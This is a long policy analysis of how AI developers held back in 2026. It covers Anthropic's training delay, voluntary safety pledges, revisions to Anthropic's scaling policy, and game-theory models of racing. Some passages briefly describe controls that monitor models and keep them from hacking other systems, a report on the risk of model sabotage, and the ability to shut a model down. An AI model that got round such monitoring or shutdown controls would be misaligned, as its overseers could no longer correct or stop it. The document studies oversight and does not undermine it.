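On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Earlier, in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had dropped a written promise to pause, according to a timeline in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026).

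The essay listed postponing training and delaying releases as separate steps, though some news reports described the postponed training as a delayed release. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this pause had delayed some launches. The company had limited its own staff's use of another model while it continued testing. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

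Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. But it is still selling its existing models, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that smaller-scale research continues. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

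By November, many people expected this kind of restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The companies' heads followed with their own call in September.

The table applies the last two parts of the test to each case from 2026. It assumes that the companies could have gone ahead lawfully, which is most doubtful for the pauses that followed a hack.

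| Case | What the company gave up | Did others expect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April to June | About two months of general sales | Few people did beforehand | Costly, but a first example more than an established norm |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Perhaps some early sales | Unclear | Impossible to tell from a product trial |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About a tenth of its hacking score | Unclear | Partial forbearance at most |
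| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | Yes, among staff who wanted slower development | Part repair, part forbearance |
| OpenAI's second pause | Eleven days of work on its most capable models | Yes | Part repair, part forbearance |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of its riskier training | Yes, among staff | Part repair, part forbearance |
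| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Yes | Forbearance, if the chips were available |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Some research speed | Yes | Forbearance, if it outlasts the experiment |
| Anthropic's halt on general releases | Sales of new models | Yes | Forbearance, if the models were otherwise ready to sell |

### How much time a delay buys

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

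The likely reason is that Anthropic postponed one large training run but not the smaller experiments that produce better methods. If researchers spend the extra weeks improving those methods, the run starts later but produces a better model. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, but a net delay of two to three days would mean recovering more than nine-tenths of the 42 days. Both claims can be true because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's schedule, while the forecasters are talking about when AI becomes dangerous. A company can fall six weeks behind its rivals without delaying the danger by six weeks, especially if the rivals keep going.

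Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, provided that Anthropic keeps it up for the whole period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. It generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A waiting period probably slows progress more than a postponed run because it applies again with each new model.

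These figures are forecasts from a model, and the ranges around the medians are wide. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find small steps inadequate. Still, it called Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible".

A delay can also free staff for safety work. A hundred people over six weeks is more than eleven person-years. Anthropic could have reassigned them without postponing anything, but then it would have had fewer people to run the training.

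Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice only to seem like a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. This kind of competition has limits. In September, Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

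### Chips, liability and publicity

Skeptics offer less flattering explanations for this restraint, including a shortage of computing power. Companies use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so postponing a training run frees chips for paying customers. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* calls it "pretty convenient" to propose a pause in which competitors stop developing while Anthropic's revenue continues.

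A record of how the chips were used during the six weeks would help settle this. If they all went to paying customers and the new start date matched the opening of a data center, shortage would explain the timing better than safety. If the chips were used for safety tests or stood idle, Anthropic gave something up. For a finished model, it would help to know whether the company releases it when new chips arrive or when its filters start catching more of the dangerous requests.

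Fear of liability could also explain much of this restraint. Under tort law, people can sue a company for harm that it causes through carelessness. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave that liability intact, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses. Restraint that comes from fear of lawsuits is closer to legal compliance than to forbearance. If that fear is the main motive, we should expect companies to hold back most where victims could trace the harm to them, and to hold back less if a legislature gives them immunity. If a developer kept withholding the same models after gaining immunity, that would show it had another reason.

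The argument that the delay was for publicity rests mainly on timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, and a coalition had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not consider the delay a serious loss. AI stocks had fallen after the September call for a general slowdown.

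The desire for publicity is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's summer pause, because the company said nothing about the pause for weeks. Restraint that a company discloses only later is better evidence of sincerity than restraint it announces in advance.

Some outsiders may soon be able to check. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators embedded at Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators might be able to see whether a model was finished, how the chips were being used and what managers wrote down before deciding to wait.

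Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Axios reported that when the company reassigned engineers to security work earlier in 2026, it set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. If Anthropic has also set criteria for ending the delay, the evaluators can check whether it met them before starting the training run. Without such criteria, a January start would fit the safety explanation and the skeptics' explanations equally well.

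## Written pledges that rest on good faith

Anthropic never published its early intention not to push the frontier, so people argued over what it had covered. A written pledge avoids that problem because anyone can compare its wording with what the company does.

A voluntary commitment is a published promise that no court or regulator enforces, so the company that makes it also decides whether to keep it, what it means and when to change it. The company can reinterpret an inconvenient promise, as Theodore Roosevelt did in 1912, or publish a new version. Companies are expected to keep their word, read their promises as an ordinary outsider would, and not change them when they become burdensome. That expectation restrains the company but seldom appears in the pledge itself, so a written promise can still depend on an unwritten norm.

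The law partly enforces these pledges. American consumer-protection agencies can act against companies that deceive the public, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so an outright lie about safety is risky. SB 53 also makes large developers' safety frameworks binding, but each developer can revise its own.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, the first major pledge by leading AI companies to a government. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognize AI-made sound and images,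 publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

One stated aim of the pledge was to make sure that products were safe before release, but none of its eight promises was to withhold a model that failed its tests. A company could run every test, report alarming results and still release the model, so the pledge supported restraint mainly by giving outsiders grounds to object.

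The White House also changed which models the pledges covered between the two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders would have promised nothing until it overtook them. The September text covered models more powerful than each company's own best.

The companies set no deadlines and agreed to no monitoring. They said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

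### How well companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

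The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 earned nothing, none earned more than two of the three points, and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology.

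Some of the high scores make the companies look better than they should. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The commitment on AI-made sound and images scored 92%, largely because half the companies had no models that produce either and passed automatically. Without that commitment's four indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Other scores were too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did the opposite. Meta earned its point on protecting children for partnering with child-safety groups, although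 encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anyone's behavior. A developer that would have tested its models anyway gets the same points as one that started because it had promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as evidence and have companies report after six months, for example, on what they did for each promise.

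Their study describes a single moment, whereas the Future of Life Institute publishes a recurring index in which outside experts grade the developers. Its July 2026 edition found that companies had weakened their commitments. The institute is a campaign group and has a stake in that finding, but the biggest change to Anthropic's framework that year is not in dispute, because Anthropic announced it.

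### Seoul, 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. This group was more international than the one in Washington. It included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two developers from the United Arab Emirates, as well as xAI and most of the large American companies.

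Each company promised to define the level of risk it would find intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Of the four collective pledges between 2023 and 2026, only Seoul's included an explicit promise to hold a model back. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

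Each company sets its own limit and judges its own safeguards, which weakens these pledges. Suppose one developer calls a model intolerable if it could help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, and another only if it could help a complete beginner. Both can keep the same pledge even if the second releases a model that the first must hold back.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still lacked one a year after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time but missed the later date it had set for a final version. The pledge named no penalty for these failures.

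### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration also preferred voluntary arrangements, and it kept one of them partly secret. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that let the government vet the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that White House officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, which the government then kept private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on behalf of several advocates to publish the framework. While the terms remain secret, few outsiders can recognize a breach and object to it.

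The administration made its next agreement in public. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

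- **Internal controls** that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, that assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

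The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an accomplishment in itself.

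The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and a White House task force added some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer, with the White House saying that companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same January date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

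As Stan points out, the deal sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then delay the auditor's access until summer. It would also choose and pay its own auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about auditors.

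Like the 2023 commitments, the accord contains no promise to withhold anything. Under it, companies should fix the problems that auditors find, but they may keep selling the model in the meantime. Microsoft and Amazon signed in both 2023 and 2024 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies for their own declaration. Under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. That would cover accidents like the Hugging Face hack. But under the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the company decides when to shut a model down.

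The promise of outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never admitted outside testers could argue that refusing them is its existing practice. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this requires little in countries that have no such standards.

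Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks, and recognized a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage. Everyone agreed to share warnings about serious incidents.

The declaration has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four collective pledges, and only the Seoul pledge covers the leading American developers and at least one Chinese rival.

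The Paris call's text and list of signatories changed within a day of its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's launch-day copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named six governments and ten companies and noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's copy, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, making nine governments, but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It also adds the word "verification" to a passage on what the participants urgently want. Few readers would notice such small edits without keeping dated copies.

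### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Companies make their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks, published policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before those safeguards were ready. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, titled an essay that autumn "RSPs are pauses done right".

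A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses. Anthropic (2026) still lists them in the policy's public history:

- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended.
- It had replaced some of its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
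- In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk, and a company acting in bad faith would probably have kept quiet about a three-day delay. Still, version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said that a tight schedule led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but people who had relied on quarterly testing could now expect half as many tests.

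In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level, ASL-3. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders and by anyone else on the staff whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have corrected a standard that nobody could have met, but Anthropic made the change just eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard.

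The threshold for AI research changed in a similar way. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to be sure. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

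Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated February 24, 2026, also ended the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It said that if it paused to build safeguards while the others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

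The company promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. It turned some stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights. In exchange, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of explicitly nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

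### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and then invoke an exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the most honest choice. They also valued the Risk Reports because these cover some models that a company uses only internally and explain the company's reasons for going ahead.

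The critics' objections are also substantial. A company faces a scandal if it releases a dangerous model after promising to pause, but it may face very little backlash if it publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have shown governments that the danger was serious. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and an independent party had to review a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report.

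They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should lobby harder for laws to solve it, and that the company had done less than its own reasoning called for. Amodei has since partly met this objection by calling for a compulsory waiting period.

A weakness in the case for honesty is that it assumes Anthropic would not have kept its promise to pause. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely but not impossible, and even an uncertain promise makes a pause somewhat more likely, because breaking it is embarrassing.

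Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression, and they note that people still disagree about how strong the commitment had ever been. They describe no case in which Anthropic broke the promise by training a model that the policy forbade, and Anthropic had always said that the policy would change. But people rely on a promise to pause for times when pausing would be a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one because pausing alone had come to look like too large a sacrifice. By the standard of good faith, the critics have the stronger argument.

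Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request an outside review of a Risk Report. This partly addressed the complaint about self-assessment. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had already given up this pledge before its summer pause and November delay, so its restraint evidently did not depend on the pledge. But without a pledge, nobody outside the company could have counted on that restraint in advance.

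### Escape clauses at three companies

An escape clause lets a company relax a promise if competitors do not keep a similar one. Anthropic had such a clause from the start, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later added their own.

| Framework | If safeguards are not ready | What could excuse the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause development and deployment | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
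| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause development and deployment | A rival that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Possibly put development or release on hold | Other developers not adopting similar measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at the "High" level of capability; at "Critical", no further development either | A rival's high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
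| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | None needed for the stronger measures, which are now recommendations |

Anthropic's first exception covered something like a war. The second could have applied to ordinary competition, since a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would work hard to persuade the US government to regulate the danger. But the clause was in a footnote, which helps explain why so many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

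The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements in response to a rival. The April 2025 version added one. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's action has actually changed the risks, and must publicly admit that it is relaxing its requirements. It must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These terms are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, because a rival that is merely getting close does not count. The public admission may be the most useful condition, since everyone else would know that OpenAI was using the clause.

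The same framework also provides the clearest example of a written threshold affecting a developer's decision. Its "Critical" level was one reason, along with the hack, for OpenAI's first pause in 2026.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser from the start. The first version, from May 2024, said that if a model approached a dangerous level too early, the company would put work on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests, which gave it a way to continue. The February 2025 version described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

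Under Anthropic's old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Under its new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. A conditional commitment, in which a company holds back only if its rivals do, can work if each company can tell what the others are doing. But a company often has little way of inspecting a rival's safeguards, and none of the three frameworks gives an outsider the power to decide whether companies' safeguards are comparable. The auditors whom the White House accord requires will examine each company's own controls, rather than compare them with those of its rivals.

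## Competition and promises that depend on rivals

A company that promises to hold back only if its rivals do needs to find out quickly when a rival stops holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can estimate how quickly. It also distinguishes companies that don't hold back because they want to get ahead of their rivals from those that only fear falling behind.

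### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a strong model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold it back or sell it. The payoffs in the table stand for everything a company cares about, including money, influence and safety. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
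| **A goes ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by also going ahead and 0 by holding back. So A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both go ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. In the standard notation, T (for temptation) is the payoff from going ahead alone, R is the payoff when both hold back, and P is the payoff when both go ahead.

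If the companies face this choice repeatedly, a company that breaches today can lose its rival's restraint later. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. A payoff n rounds away then counts for δⁿ of its value. Suppose a rival notices a breach after k rounds and goes ahead in every round after that.

A company that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth

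R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A company that breaks the norm gets T for k rounds and P in every later round, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k · P / (1 − δ)

Restraint holds when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The left-hand side is the weight the company puts on everything that happens after its rival finds out. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold on the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

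| Weight on the next round | Noticed after 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0.410 |
| δ = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.130 |

With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, restraint holds if a breach stays hidden for three rounds but fails if it stays hidden for four. Holding back forever is worth 15, while a breach is worth 14.76 with a three-round lag and 16.81 with a four-round lag. At δ = 0.6, restraint fails with a lag of only two rounds.

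Secrecy in AI lengthens the time it takes rivals to find out what others are doing. They can see a public release the day it happens, but they may not learn for months that a company is using a stronger model internally. A norm about releases is therefore easier to maintain than one about training.

δ falls when the race is expected to end sooner, because it includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a company would normally give the next round a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that somebody will have won for good by then, its δ falls to 0.6.

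A larger prize raises the threshold for restraint. If T rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and at δ = 0.8 restraint survives only if rivals notice a breach after a single round. If T rises above 11, restraint fails at that δ even if rivals notice that quickly.

Shared danger has the opposite effect. If both companies expect an open race to end badly enough that P falls from 1 to −3, the bar drops to 0.25, and restraint survives a lag of six rounds at δ = 0.8. Warnings about a race can therefore help prevent one, unless they also lead each company to believe that the winner will escape the danger.

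The formula makes restraint look easier to sustain than it is in two ways. It assumes that the rival punishes forever, even though punishing also hurts the rival, and that nobody punishes by mistake. A false rumor of a secret training run could end restraint that both companies had kept. Even when the condition holds, repetition only makes restraint possible. Someone still has to start it, and because a company gains nothing by holding back alone, going ahead in every round is also stable.

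The condition must also hold for each side separately. *Democracy by Deterrence* (2022), by Gretchen Helmke, Mary Kroeger and Jack Paine, models two parties that can lawfully tilt elections in their own favor. Each holds back because it fears retaliation, and restraint fails when one side gains more than the other from legal loopholes. In the numbers above, a δ of 0.8 and a lag of two rounds give 0.64. If T is 5 for developer A and 9 for developer B, A would keep the norm but B would break it, and A would then have no reason to continue alone. A norm that covers only public releases could fail this way if one company can use its strongest models to speed up its own research and another depends on sales.

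### The assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company goes ahead even if it is certain that its rival will wait. Some AI developers would say this does not describe them. If going ahead alone is dangerous enough, a company may prefer joint restraint to winning.

Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it goes ahead alone, 2 if both go ahead and 0 if it holds back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the company's average payoff is 4q for holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, for going ahead. The company holds back if 4q ≥ q + 2, so it must think its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back.

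A company in an assurance game will hold back if it has good information that its rivals are holding back, because it would not take advantage of their restraint. A truthful inspector's report that everyone was holding back could therefore be enough to keep them all doing so. The same report would change nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a company holds back only if it fears punishment.

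Assurance is harder with more rivals. If a company has three rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 73%, above the two-thirds threshold at which the company would hold back too. With a fourth such rival, the chance falls to just under 66%, below the threshold. A company with a lead loses less by holding back alone. If its payoff from doing so rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. If the payoff rises to 2, the company holds back regardless of what it expects its rivals to do.

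### Formal models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), is an early formal model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the world avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

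Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. If it cuts its own safety level to just under s − Δ, it wins and can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. It will do this whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently, whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of avoiding disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the probability falls to 30%.

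In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's skill, because a team that knows the race is close also knows how much safety it must give up to win. This is compatible with the repeated game, where faster discovery helps, because the information needed there is whether rivals are holding back, not how good they are. An evaluator could in principle disclose whether teams are holding back and keep their skill confidential.

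In 2026, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn developed a newer model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each company spends a larger share on speed as more companies join the race. If one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Cutting off computing power does not always help, because extra resources may let companies spend more on safety as well when there are few of them.

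The model also explains why companies might keep racing toward something they expect to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, but racing gives it a chance to win. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each of two companies and that winning is worth 16. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one company races and 25% if both do. A company that stays out while its rival races has an expected payoff of −20. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −25 + 8, or −17, so it joins. If its rival stays out, however, racing yields −20 + 16, or −4, while staying out yields 0. This is an assurance game, in which each company would rather stay out if it could be sure that the other would too.

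Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled the timing of AI releases in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two companies can release at once or spend a period on testing, and whoever releases first gains a larger share of the market. That advantage can lead both to release too early, even if testing would reveal every danger. In some cases, early release is only one of several stable outcomes, and each company rushes because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

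In their model, each company can also wait too long for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. But they assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product to prevent further harm. Nobody can withdraw published model weights, so the model probably understates the harm from a mistaken release when developers publish them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The employees' letter of late July, "Pacing the Frontier", made a similar request to the US government and soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Its signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum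 grows for safety slowdown* interpreted the letter as a response to a prisoner's dilemma, but people in an assurance game would make the same request, mainly because they would need a government to assure each company that the others were keeping their word.

AI companies were competing for a very large prize, and Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless wrote in early September that racing "at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* paired this with a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Audits are one of the few ways to help rivals learn of a breach sooner, so a company that wanted joint restraint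 would normally have reason to support them, though it might still object to how a particular bill was drafted.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay that turned these requests into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier company, who would check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
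- **Coordination among companies in democratic countries** on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress.
- **Global coordination**, including with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

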